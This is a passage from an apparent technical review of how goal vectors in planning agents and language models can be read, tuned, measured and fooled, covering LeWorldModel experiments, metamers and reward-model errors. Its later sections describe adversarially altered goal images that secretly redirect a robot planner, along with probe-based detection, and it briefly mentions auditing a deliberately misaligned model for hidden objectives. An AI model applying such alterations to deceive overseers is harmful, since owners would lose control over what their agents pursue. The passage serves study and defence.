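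*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) makes the re-encoding check part of training. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both models so that the reconstructed activation matches the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents given these descriptions outperformed the baselines on a benchmark that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without that model's training data.

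This is good evidence that the descriptions help people find hidden objectives, but a useful description can still contain false statements. If a phrase such as "in a red kitchen" doesn't affect the second model's reconstruction, training is unlikely to remove it. A person can delete one phrase at a time and measure whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, either the phrase has no support in the vector or the rest of the description already covers it.

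All four works are about language models. An explainer for a robot's goal vectors would need to be trained on those vectors, with either correct descriptions or a second model to do the reconstruction.

### Goals tuned against preferences

A person can also adjust a goal vector directly until the agent behaves better. In *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Zhao, Lian and colleagues do this with agents that play Minecraft. They encode an ordinary prompt as a vector of 512 numbers and let the agent play many times. They then use the game's rewards or human judges to select the best and worst attempts, typically 180 of each.

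The policy π stays frozen, and only the vector *g* changes. For each pair of a good and a bad attempt, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [Σ_good log(π(*a*|*s*, *g*) / π(*a*|*s*, *g*_ref)) − Σ_bad log(π(*a*|*s*, *g*) / π(*a*|*s*, *g*_ref))])

σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, *g*_ref is the vector before the update, and each sum runs over the steps of one attempt. The loss falls when the new vector makes the good attempt's actions more likely and the bad attempt's less likely. Zhao and colleagues repeat the procedure with new attempts for up to three rounds.

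Across 17 tasks, the average relative improvement was 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1, the two existing agents tested. A few tasks with very low starting scores raise these averages a lot. For example, GROOT went from 1.2% to 7.4% on one task, a gain of 517%, while its median gain over the 17 tasks was 34%. In altered worlds, with new locations, landscapes or tools, the average gains were 73.8% for GROOT and 36.9% for STEVE-1.

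| GROOT's success rate | Familiar worlds, before → after | Altered worlds, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mining obsidian | 42.0% → 57.2% | 4.2% → 8.2% |
| Pumpkin task | 48.3% → 57.8% | 16.6% → 25.8% |
| Making a crafting table | 5.4% → 14.6% | 6.0% → 18.4% |

Tuning all 86 million of the policy's weights sometimes worked better in familiar worlds, but the tuned vector did better in altered worlds on all six tasks compared. The method depends on skills the agent already has. STEVE-1 scored zero on two tasks in familiar worlds both before and after tuning, and it got worse on another.

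For wood collection, Zhao and colleagues tuned goal vectors starting from five different prompts, and each tuned vector beat the best prompt that people had found. The original prompt is therefore no longer a good guide to the goal the vector encodes, since tuning produced behavior that none of the prompts achieved. They call the space of goal vectors semantically meaningful, but judge the tuned vectors by performance and don't translate any of them. Better results in altered worlds suggest that a vector isn't tied to particular scenes, but it could still encode an unwanted habit that happened to accompany high rewards.

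Tuned vectors can be hard to translate into words outside Minecraft too. Zhao and colleagues also improved OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, by tuning the vectors that represent the words of its instruction. The tuned vectors need not match any words, so replacing each with its nearest word may produce a misleading sentence or nonsense. People have also recovered unreadable prompts from a robot model.

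One way to read a tuned vector, suggested by Zhao and colleagues' loss, is to add up log(π(*a*|*s*, *g*) / π(*a*|*s*, *g*_ref)) over the steps of any recorded attempt, where *g*_ref is the original prompt's vector. The total measures how much more or less likely the tuned vector makes that behavior. If tuning raises the probability of each action from 0.5 to 0.6 in a ten-step attempt to walk straight to a tree, the whole sequence becomes about six times as likely. If tuning lowers each probability from 0.5 to 0.4 in a ten-step attempt that wanders, that sequence becomes about a tenth as likely.

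Sorting thousands of recordings by this total would show which behavior the tuning encouraged and which it discouraged, without running the agent. As with nearest neighbours, this method can't show a behavior that is missing from the recordings. It also needs a control, such as the same ranking for a vector tuned on attempts labelled good or bad at random. If both rankings put the same recordings at the top, the preferences probably aren't the reason.

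## Measuring which states count as close to the goal

Even an accurate translation of a goal vector doesn't show how much a state can differ from the goal and still score well. If the decoded picture shows a block in the middle of the table, it doesn't show whether a block two centimeters to the left would also count. The scoring rule determines that, and anyone with a simulator can measure it. Researchers have made most of these measurements on latent planners, especially LeWorldModel, a small model with public weights.

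### How LeWorldModel uses a goal image

The model introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026) has two networks. The encoder turns a camera image into a vector of 192 numbers. The predictor uses that vector and a block of five actions to predict the vector of the image that follows. Both networks learn from recorded episodes by reducing the squared prediction error. The loss also includes a penalty called SIGReg, which keeps the encoder from giving every image the same vector by pushing the vectors toward a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction.

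The trained model then plans toward a goal image in six steps:

1. The encoder turns the goal image into the goal vector *z*_g and the current camera image into a starting vector.
2. A search program draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 actions long.
3. For each sequence, the predictor runs five times, feeding each output back in as the next input, and ends with a predicted final vector *ẑ*.
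4. The program computes the cost of each sequence, ‖*ẑ* − *z*_g‖², which is the sum of the squared differences over the 192 numbers.
5. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, draws 300 new ones that resemble them, and repeats this 10 to 30 times.
6. The robot carries out the resulting plan, and the program starts again from a new camera image.

The goal image affects the plan only through *z*_g in step 4, and the search uses the costs only to rank candidates. The plan is therefore good only if the predictions are accurate and a lower cost means the state is closer to the one the person wanted. Whether lower costs mean closer states depends only on the encoder, so a person can test this without planning.

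The tests below use five simulated tasks. In Push-T, a disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Reacher uses a two-jointed arm. In Two-Room, a dot has to pass through a doorway, and in PointMaze, a ball moves through a maze.

### Changing one thing and encoding again

The basic test needs a simulator, because a simulator supplies both the picture and the true state.

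1. Take a recorded scene and encode its image.
2. Render the same state again with nothing changed, encode it, and check that the distance between the two vectors is close to zero.
3. Change one thing, such as the block's position by four pixels, then render and encode the scene. This picture is a counterfactual render.
4. Write down the size of the change and the distance between the vectors.
5. Repeat with larger changes, other objects and many scenes, and divide every distance by the typical distance between unrelated scenes.

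The second step caught a serious error during the work for *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which used such renders to study deliberately altered goal images. On Push-T, Two-Room and Cube, a fresh render of an unchanged state had a squared distance of at most 0.34 from the recorded frame, while moving the relevant object gave more than 200. On Reacher, the renderer drew the checkered floor in a slightly shifted position, so a fresh render of the same arm pose had a squared distance of 223 from the recorded frame. That is more than the 193 produced by turning the arm 23 degrees.

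Replacing the goal image with this render of the same state lowered planning success from 56% to 27%, and replacing the camera frames instead lowered it to 30%. Skipping the second step would have led someone to blame the arm for a failure caused by the floor. For Reacher, the researchers switched to recorded frames that showed the arm in another pose.

The encoder also responds to the floor pattern. Any tolerance below 223 rejects a perfectly placed arm if the pattern has shifted, so the floor is part of what a Reacher goal vector picks out, even if nobody intended it to be.

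A second kind of test needs no new renders. It compares the distance between two recorded frames' vectors with the distance between their logged physical states. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) did this with 10,000 frames per task, about 100 million pairs, and grouped the pairs by physical distance, which makes it possible to see at what range the vector distance stops being informative. The drawback is that two recorded frames differ in many ways, so the tester has to choose which quantities to include in the physical distance and how to weight them.

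### Readable information with little influence

Hu and colleagues summarized such pairs by their rank correlation, which is 1 if embedding distance and physical distance put the pairs in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For LeWorldModel it was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube. For DINO-WM, an earlier planner with the same cost function but a frozen DINO encoder, it was 0.70 and 0.46.

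The zero correlation on Cube is surprising because a linear probe on LeWorldModel's vectors explains about 99% of the variance in the cube's position. But the physical distance used for the correlation covered nine quantities, including the gripper's position, angle and opening, while the task checks only the cube. The correlation might be different if the distance covered only the cube's position.

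Hu and colleagues attribute the gap between probes and distances to low metric leverage, meaning that the directions that encode the state contribute little to the average squared distance.

Their proof that perfect decodability guarantees nothing about distance uses a construction much like the block and the lamp. The vector has *d*_z numbers. The state takes up *d*_q of them, each multiplied by a factor α, and the others are unrelated noise with variance 1. Dividing by α recovers the state exactly, whatever α is. The correlation between squared embedding distance and squared state distance is

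ρ = 1 / √(1 + (*d*_z − *d*_q) / (α⁴ *d*_q))

and it goes to zero as α shrinks. For a vector of 192 numbers and the six quantities that describe a Push-T scene, α = 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.04. Even α = 1 gives only 0.18, because six directions out of 192 contribute about 3% of the squared distance. SIGReg pushes toward equal variance in every direction, so an encoder that satisfied it perfectly and kept the state in six of them would score about as low as LeWorldModel did. This is only a rough comparison, since the real encoder spreads the state over many more directions, but a low correlation can arise without anything having shrunk the state.

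Sometimes the encoder has lost the information. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trained LeWorldModel on scenes with two balls that both mattered for the task. The embedding distance tracked the position of one ball but not the position of the ball the agent controlled, and the paper concludes that the encoder captured only one of the balls. A distance test alone can't distinguish a missing quantity from an underweighted one, so it is worth training a probe as well.

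### Calibrating the distance

Hu and colleagues propose SCALE, a remedy that adds a third term to LeWorldModel's loss. The term is one minus the correlation between squared embedding distances and squared state distances, computed over 4,096 pairs of frames sampled at every training step. SCALE needs the true state only during training and leaves the planner unchanged.

They also trained a control that used the same state information differently. A small extra network had to predict the state from the vector, which makes the state easy to read from the vector but doesn't force it to affect the distance. Each cell below gives the rank correlation and then the planning success, averaged over five search budgets for one of the two search methods.

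| Task | LeWorldModel | With SCALE | With state prediction | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13, 63.9% | 0.77, 68.3% | 0.18, 69.1% | 0.70, 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18, 78.8% | 0.53, 81.4% | 0.17, 80.0% | 0.46, 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00, 64.3% | 0.56, 70.8% | 0.03, 68.4% | 0.46, 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41, 82.5% | 0.77, 92.7% | 0.41, 83.3% | 0.85, 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52, 80.9% | 0.80, 83.4% | 0.52, 78.7% | 0.50, 90.4% |

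SCALE beat LeWorldModel in all ten combinations of task and search method, by 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points. The control beat LeWorldModel in seven combinations, tied it in one, and did worse in the two PointMaze combinations.

This is decent evidence that the distance itself matters, but the correlation is a poor predictor of success. On Push-T, SCALE raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.77 and the success rate by about four points, but the control had a correlation of only 0.18 and did slightly better than SCALE. DINO-WM had the second-highest correlation on that task and the lowest success rate. Its relative prediction error there was about eight times LeWorldModel's, and ordering real states correctly doesn't help a planner if its predicted states are wrong.

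Hu and colleagues prove a bound that separates these two sources of error. The chosen plan's squared state distance to the goal exceeds that of the best of *M* candidates by at most

2*s*√(*M*(1 − ρ)) + a term that grows with the prediction error

where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' squared distances and ρ is the correlation among those candidates. The bound is loose. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the first term alone allows the chosen plan to be about 3.5 standard deviations worse than the best one.

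Other results on state prediction are mixed. When Zeng and colleagues added it to LeWorldModel, success rose from 70% to 81% on Cube and from 83% to 96% on Two-Room, but fell from 82% to 67% on Reacher. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added it to a model already trained to infer each action from the images before and after it. Success rose on all four tasks, with the largest gain on Reacher, from 63% to 85%. So state prediction can help a lot in some set-ups, and the control's modest results may depend on how Hu and colleagues built it.

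### States in the wrong order

A correlation over many pairs doesn't show which of two particular outcomes a planner will prefer. In the Cube failure that Zeng and colleagues replayed, a cube left 10.00 cm from its target had a lower cost than one left 1.49 cm away (207.37 against 345.24), although the task allows an error of only 4 cm. Any cost threshold that accepts the better outcome therefore also accepts the worse one. A closer match of the arm doesn't explain the lower cost, because the whole physical state, including the arm, was also closer to the goal in the better outcome (a distance of 0.47 against 2.03).

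To find out how common such errors are, Zeng and colleagues counted three kinds of wrong ordering, which they call collapses.

*Physical distinguishability collapse* tests whether an encoder places physically near states closer together than physically distant ones. Each comparison uses a recorded frame, a second frame from the physically nearest quarter of a reference pool, and a third from the farthest quarter. The comparison fails if the far frame is at least as close to the recorded frame in the embedding as the near one is. Random guessing would fail half the time.

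The test for *physical invariance collapse* starts from comparisons that the encoder orders correctly, then changes the brightness or tint of all three images or adds a faint checker pattern. A comparison fails if the order flips, because nothing physical has changed.

*Counterfactual dynamics collapse* concerns predictions. The test runs seven different action sequences from one state in the simulator and compares the outcomes in pairs. In some pairs the outcomes are physically far apart, and in others they are nearly the same. The comparison fails if the encoder orders the real outcomes correctly but the predictor reverses that order.

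Their own method, PhyLatent, adds five training terms aimed at these failures. The table shows LeWorldModel's rate first and PhyLatent's second.

| | Cube | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability collapse | 45.5% → 32.8% | 47.7% → 26.7% | 47.6% → 33.5% | 38.4% → 30.7% |
| Invariance collapse | 19.6% → 11.0% | 17.2% → 4.7% | 18.6% → 7.7% | 9.9% → 3.4% |
| Counterfactual collapse | 14.5% → 7.7% | 14.1% → 9.2% | 15.5% → 15.1% | 6.6% → 2.1% |
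| Planning success | 69.7% → 81.7% | 83.2% → 96.8% | 82.3% → 82.2% | 84.5% → 85.5% |

A rate of 45.5% is hardly better than guessing, yet the same model succeeds at Cube about 70% of the time. This may be partly because many Cube episodes are easy. Bhosikar and colleagues found that the cube was already within tolerance at the start of 73% of their Cube episodes.

The rates also measure something slightly different from the planner's cost, because Zeng and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1 before comparing and the planner doesn't. A better rate doesn't always mean better planning. On Reacher, distinguishability collapse fell by 14 points but success didn't change. When they removed one of the five training terms on Cube, the collapse rate fell from 32.8% to 28.9%, but success also dropped by about two points.

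### Does the block barely count?

Unlike Hu and colleagues, Bhosikar and colleagues concluded that the block has a considerable influence on embedding distance in Push-T. They ran the one-change test on 4,000 scenes, in which unrelated scenes are typically 19.7 apart in the embedding. Moving the block by one pixel moved the vector by 0.82 on average, and moving the disc by one pixel moved it by 0.28. In another test, they gave one scene the block position and angle of a second scene and left the disc where it was. This change alone reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes.

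They still got nearly the same low correlation as Hu and colleagues, 0.16 over 6.3 million pairs. Sorting the pairs by the physical distance between the scenes shows why.

| Scene pairs | Typical distance between the blocks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51 pixels | 0.16 |
| Closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 0.57 |
| Closest 5% | 14 pixels | 0.41 |
| Farthest 95% | 53 pixels | 0.11 |

The embedding distance grows quickly as the block moves away and then levels off. It reaches 59% of the distance between unrelated scenes at 16 pixels and 88% at 32 pixels. The blocks in two random scenes are usually about 50 pixels apart, where the curve is flat and the order of the distances is mostly noise. Averaging over all pairs therefore hides the shorter range in which the distance orders states reliably.

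The measurements therefore don't conflict, but the 0.13 is not evidence that the block has little weight. Hu and colleagues are still right that the cost gives poor guidance among distant states, since it hardly distinguishes a block 40 pixels from its target from one 80 pixels away. This is a handicap for a planner, but the cost near the target matters more for identifying the satisfaction set. Push-T allows an error of about 9 pixels, which is on the steep part of the curve.

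The set of accepted states still has the wrong proportions. A tolerance just wide enough to accept a block 9 pixels out of place is an embedding distance of roughly 7. If the distance grows steadily over that range, the same tolerance accepts a disc about 26 pixels out of place, although the task requires the disc to be within 9 pixels too.

It is unclear whether saturation accounts for the results on other tasks, because Bhosikar and colleagues measured the geometry only on Push-T. It could explain some of Zeng and colleagues' high distinguishability rates. Their "near" frames come from the nearest quarter of the pool, and on Push-T most of that quarter would lie beyond the closest 5%. Saturation can't explain why the successful Cube outcome scored 345, because the cube was only 1.49 cm off, which should be on the steep part of the curve. Bhosikar and colleagues found that moving only the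 cube by 8 cm in the public Cube model gave a median squared distance of 222, so most of the 345 probably came from something other than the cube. A test that changed only the arm would show whether it was responsible.

### Editing a goal by adding a direction

The shape of the embedding also matters for changing a goal vector without making a new image. In the block and lamp example, moving the goal one unit to the right always meant adding 0.1 to the first number. If LeWorldModel's vectors also had a "block to the right" direction, someone could measure it once and add it in any amount to any goal.

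Bhosikar and colleagues compared the direction in which the vector starts to move under a tiny shift of the block with the direction of its actual change under a larger shift. The cosine between the two was at least 0.90 for shifts of 2 to 4 pixels, then fell to 0.82 at 8 pixels, 0.65 at 16, and 0.28 at 32, so the direction that encodes the block's movement rotates as the block moves. Turning the block gave the same pattern, with the cosine falling from 0.93 at 5 degrees to 0.30 at 45.

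Adding a fixed direction to a goal vector, even at the best possible length, removes only part of the squared distance to the correct vector. The share removed equals the squared cosine between that direction and the change needed, which is about 67% for an 8-pixel move, 42% for 16 pixels and 8% for 32. After a 16-pixel edit, the vector is still about 9 away from the correct one, as far as if the block were misplaced by more than 10 pixels, so the edit would miss Push-T's own tolerance.

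These figures assume a direction measured in the scene being edited. A direction from another scene would do worse and could also move the disc, because no fixed direction represents the block in every scene. Within a single scene, the block's and disc's effects are nearly perpendicular. Across scenes, however, Bhosikar and colleagues needed 52 of about 101 active dimensions to cover 90% of the block's effect, and those same dimensions held 60% of the disc's effect. Adding a fixed direction should work better for the disc, whose cosine stayed near 0.88 out to 16 pixels. These results come from one model and one task. Bhosikar and colleagues' own editing attempts also changed the encoder's weights, so the consequences for edited goal vectors are inferred from the geometry.

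Editing the scene and encoding it again is safer than editing the vector directly. When Bhosikar and colleagues gave the planner a clean render of the goal with the block 17 pixels from its old target, success at the old target fell from 87% to 18%, as expected if the goal had moved. With a clean render of the unchanged goal, success was 85%, so rendering itself had little effect. Without a simulator, a person can look for a recorded frame that shows the wanted arrangement. If only the vector is available, it is best to change it in small steps and measure the direction again after each one.

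### Distance across a wall

All these tests compare embedding distance with physical distance, but straight-line physical distance can mislead when there are obstacles. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied a ball in two rooms joined by a doorway. Their planner uses a frozen encoder, I-JEPA, and, like LeWorldModel, scores predicted outcomes by embedding distance to the goal image. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, its image looks almost like the goal image, so that position scores well even though the ball still has to travel a long way through the doorway.

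In one test, researchers rendered the ball at 688 positions in each of 16 cases, made from four room layouts with four goals each. They then compared pairs of positions to check whether the one with the shorter legal route to the goal also had the lower cost. It did in 71.9% of pairs over the whole map, but in only 48.5% of pairs on the far side of the wall, which is no better than guessing. The planner reached the goal in 21 of 25 attempts that started in the same room as the goal and in 6 of 25 that started in the other room. It succeeded in 4 of the 23 attempts where the wall blocked the straight line to the goal.

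A tester who used straight-line distance as the reference could easily miss this. Hu and colleagues' physical distance for Two-Room is the straight line between two positions of the dot, so DINO-WM's 0.85 there shows that its embedding captures the dot's position well, but not whether it captures where the door is. Straight-line distance is fine for finding out which final states count as a match, as long as the tester counts a spot just behind the wall as a failure. To predict whether the planner will reach the goal, the tester needs the length of the legal route.

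LeWorldModel also does worse on distant goals. On Two-Room, it reaches 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this drop to the planning cost. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) likewise finds that planning fails when the target lies beyond the end of the imagined sequence, even with a perfect predictor. Going through the doorway may raise the cost at first, and if the imagined sequence ends while the cost is still higher, the search discards it.

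Mylonas and Spyropoulos corrected the planner's cost function without changing the encoder or the predictor. They put a small network, called an adapter, between the embeddings and the distance calculation and trained it on the planner's own trips. Later frames of a successful trip should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so the adapter learns to give them a lower cost. Training starts with trips that begin near the goal, where the original distance is reliable, and moves the starting points farther away in stages.

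With the adapter, success rose from 54% to 98% in the two-room world and from 82% to 96% in a maze, with 50 test cases in each. When the straight line to the goal was blocked, successes rose from 4 to 22 out of 23 attempts. In the 16 layout cases, where the wall and door were in positions not used in the adapter's training, the share of correctly ordered pairs across the wall rose from 48.5% to 77.1%. The method needs a signal that indicates when the ball has reached the goal. It also needs enough starting points to cover the space, which becomes difficult when a state has more than two coordinates.

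The adapter also changes the scoring rule, so the same goal vector now has a different satisfaction set. It was trained on the order of frames on the way to the goal, so nothing in training made it preserve the weight of features that stayed constant along the way. Distances measured without the adapter no longer apply, and the one-change test has to be repeated with the new rule.

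## Searching for wrong states that match the goal vector

The tests so far compare recorded scenes or change one thing at a time, by an amount the tester picks. An agent that optimises its score instead compares many candidates and keeps the best match, so a wrong state that matches well can determine what the agent does even if such states are rare.

A false match is a scene that passes the scoring rule but isn't what the person wanted. If a tester scores 10,000 random scenes against a goal vector and finds no false matches, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 such scenes are false matches. But LeWorldModel's planner scores up to 9,000 candidates for each plan. If these came from the same mix of scenes, two or three could be false matches, and the planner will choose one if nothing else scores better. After the first round, the planner also draws new candidates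 that resemble the best ones, so one false match leads it to others. The tester therefore has to search for false matches as well as test random scenes.

### What to search for

The obvious target is the wrong state with the best score, but it is often uninformative. In the scene with the block and the lamp, the person accepts a block within 0.2 units of its place. The best-scoring wrong state is a block just beyond 0.2, which is a near miss. A more useful search looks for the worst state that still passes:

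maximise error(*s*) subject to distance(encoder(*s*), *z*) ≤ *e*

Here error(*s*) is how far state *s* is from what the person wanted. In the toy scene, this search finds the block at 2. If the search also covers positions outside the training range, it could find the block at 60, whose vector happens to be near the goal vector.

Anyone can confirm a false match by encoding the state again. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the program may have searched in the wrong place or stopped too early.

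The tester also has to choose what the search may vary. Varying a simulator's state finds only scenes that could occur in the simulator. Varying pixels directly can produce images that no camera would record, but the search is far more efficient because the program can calculate how each pixel affects the vector.

A search over pixels can change an image in many ways that barely affect its vector. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard result from linear algebra. If a smooth function has *d* inputs and its output responds to *r* independent directions of change, then small changes in the other *d* − *r* directions leave the output almost the same. LeWorldModel's images have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and its vectors have 192. Small changes in at least 150,336 directions therefore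 barely affect the vector. An encoder has to ignore most pixel-level variation, and people ignore much of it too, so this becomes a problem only when the encoder ignores something people care about.

The problem also occurs in networks that take graphs (sets of items with links between them) rather than pictures. Xu and colleagues found graphs with very different contents that produced nearly the same activations, and changes to the networks' design and training only partly reduced the effect.

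### Model metamers

Metamers are inputs that a network encodes almost identically, though people see them as different. The word comes from research on human vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour.

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers for image and speech networks by adjusting random noise until one layer of the network responded to it as it did to a natural image or a recording. People could recognise the metamers made from early layers but not those made from deep layers.

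In a later, larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than two random natural images' activations match each other. The network also had to put the metamer and the original in the same class. Volunteers sorted the images into 16 categories. Across ten image networks, their accuracy fell to near chance on metamers made from the last layers, while the networks still classified those metamers as well as the original photographs. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise.

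Four other networks were trained without labels, much like the DINO encoders, and their late-layer metamers were about as unrecognisable. Many agents take their goal vectors from encoders of this kind, usually from a late layer.

Adversarial training made networks' metamers easier to recognise. This method repeatedly finds small changes to the training images that would make the network misclassify them, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Even with adversarial training, late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images in every network tested.

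A network's score on adversarial tests is a poor guide to its metamers. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two (0.31) among 25 adversarially trained networks. Adversarial tests involve changes too small for people to notice that still alter the network's output, whereas metamers come from large, noticeable changes that barely affect its output. Someone choosing an encoder for a goal-conditioned agent therefore needs both kinds of test.

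Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a network's metamers, and their accuracy correlated closely with people's. The false matches were therefore largely specific to each network, so a second encoder may be a quick way to check a suspicious state.

### What the 2025 work changes

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting one image to match the activations of several networks in turn. With a group of convolutional networks, an older design that processes an image in small overlapping regions, the late-layer metamers stayed recognisable. Other networks identified them about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments, though accuracy varied widely among these networks.

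This supports scoring a goal with several encoders, but the approach worked much less well for transformers. Metamers from a group of ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were hard to identify. Those from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks still often put them in the wrong class. LeWorldModel's encoder is a small transformer, so the encouraging result may not carry over to it. Lukas and colleagues also measured recognition with other networks, not with volunteers. Using several encoders also can't remove a false match they all share, such as a closed drawer that looks the same with or without a knife inside.

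The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore et al., 2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which proposes many images, keeps the better ones and varies them. The algorithm tries to make an image as different as possible from a reference while preserving the response of one unit in the network, such as the output for "cup". The difference can be measured in pixels or in the activations of a middle or deep layer. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. In a middle layer it mostly changed texture and colour, and in a deep layer it mostly produced new viewpoints or several copies of the object.

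Twenty-five volunteers sorted such images into 12 categories. Images found using a standard network became easier to recognise when the search worked on deeper layers. Images found using a network trained with one version of adversarial training became harder to recognise at deeper layers. They were still easier to recognise than the standard network's images, but the gap shrank. These results suggest that a standard network tolerates many changes that make sense to people, which was not apparent from the noise-like metamers.

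This doesn't overturn the earlier results. Tausani and colleagues created their images with a generator trained on natural pictures, so the search could hardly produce noise. They also kept only one unit's response steady, and only roughly, as it fell by 34% on average in one test. Matching a goal vector is much stricter because hundreds of numbers must all stay close. Their method is still useful to a tester because it needs only the ability to run the network and read its responses. It doesn't need gradients, so it could search over the states of a simulator whose renderer doesn't supply them.

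A generator trained on natural pictures gives the tester plausible images, but it hides the implausible matches that an agent with an ordinary scoring rule might reach. Feather and colleagues left such constraints out for this reason, and found that adding a preference for smooth images made metamers easier to recognise without changing the network.

All these studies begin with a network and then test whether people or other networks recognise the results. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much a picture can change before people notice. Its program changed a reference picture step by step and used each volunteer's answers to find that point. The same procedure could measure this for a goal photograph and its owner, though the owner may not care about every noticeable change.

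### Goal images that look right but encode another goal

Most late-layer metamers look so strange that nobody would approve one as a goal. Bhosikar and colleagues studied a more worrying case, in which the goal image looks right to a person but has nearly the same vector as an image of a different scene.

The researchers began with Push-T. For each goal image, they chose a substitute scene with the block about 17 pixels from its position in the goal image, twice the error the task allows. They used the encoder's public weights to calculate a faint change to the goal image that brought its vector close to the substitute's. No pixel changed by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels, a difference people can't see. The model, planner and camera images stayed the same, and each altered run had a matching clean run with the same starting point and random numbers.

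A calculated change of up to 4 levels cut planning success from 87.0% to 32.3% over 300 episodes, while random noise of up to 8 levels had no effect. With a calculated change of up to 8 levels, success fell to 21.3%. The block ended up nearer the substituted position than the true one in 65% of those episodes, so the planner was mostly working competently towards the wrong goal.

The experiment gave similar results on two of the other three tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that reached the true goal.

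| Task | Clean goal image | Altered, up to 4 levels | Altered, up to 8 levels | Clean image of the substitute | Random noise, up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 87.7 |
| Two-Room | 86.0 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 38.4 | 87.2 |
| Reacher | 61.2 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 60.4 |
| Cube | 70.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 | 70.8 |

Performance on Cube fell much less, even though a change of up to 8 levels removed 97% of the squared distance to the substitute's vector, the same share as on Push-T. The task was less sensitive to the goal because the cube starts within tolerance of its target in most episodes, so a planner with the wrong goal could often succeed by leaving it roughly where it was. In the other 67 episodes, the planner succeeded 38.8% of the time with the clean goal and 28.4% with the altered one. With so few episodes, that drop could be chance.

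Encoding the altered image and comparing vectors shows that the Cube model is less safe than a tester would conclude from task success alone.

### Looking at the goal image

When the household robot's owner approves a photograph of forks in a drawer, the owner knows what the photograph shows. But an alteration of this kind could make the photograph's vector stand for forks on the counter, and the owner couldn't detect this by looking more closely at the photograph.

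Altering the photograph also removes the usual guarantee that the photographed scene is in the satisfaction set. Only the altered image is guaranteed to be in it, and the robot's camera will never record that image.

The published Push-T figures give a rough estimate of how far the real scene ends up from the altered goal vector. The original and substitute vectors are typically about 17 apart. A change of up to 4 levels leaves the altered vector about 6 from the substitute, and so at least 10 from the original. A tolerance of 7, roughly equivalent to the task's own allowance for the block, would therefore accept the substitute scene and reject the one in the picture.

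Some of the usual records would not reveal a change to the photograph itself. Encoding the approved photograph again gives the vector in the agent, because that vector came from the altered photograph. Comparing the file with an untouched copy would reveal tampering after approval, but not tampering before the owner first saw it.

Reading the vector is more promising than looking at the image. Bhosikar and colleagues trained a probe on clean images to predict object positions. The probe placed the block nearer the substituted position than the true one in 73% of scenes when images were altered by up to 4 levels, and in 98% at up to 8 levels. They used the probe to measure the alteration, but an overseer could use one to detect it by comparing the probe's prediction with the position a person sees in the image. The recorded frames nearest the vector should also help, because many would show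 the block in the wrong place.

The researchers had the encoder's weights and needed an image of the substitute scene. They didn't test whether an alteration made for one encoder works on another, or whether someone could make one without the weights. All four tasks were simulated, the encoder was small, and the altered images went straight into the model as files. Fooling a real camera with a printed picture would be harder. Random noise did no harm, which suggests that ordinary camera noise won't redirect a planner by accident. The risk therefore comes mainly from someone who wants to deceive the system and can both study the encoder and change the image.

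An agent would not necessarily find such images on its own. A robot arm, for example, can move objects but can't set individual pixels. An agent that operates a computer screen has more control over what its encoder receives, so the risk could be larger.

### Scores from image-language models

When the goal is a sentence, false matches can arise without any tampering. Baumli and colleagues reward an agent when the instruction's softmax share, computed over a list of instructions, passes a threshold. That share can be high even if nothing on the list fits. Suppose a screen unrelated to any of ten instructions has a cosine of 0.20 with "calculator" and 0.15 with each of the other nine. If the scaling constant is 0.01, the share for "calculator" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 94%.

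*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) provides direct evidence of such errors. The researchers altered recordings and instructions so that they no longer matched, but image-language reward models still scored them highly. The paper also used simulated reward models to test how such errors affect learning in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent had to leave rooms by a particular door. Rewards for wrong behaviour slowed learning and were worse than no instruction reward at all. A reward model that ignored the order of steps could trap the agent in a loop of useless actions.

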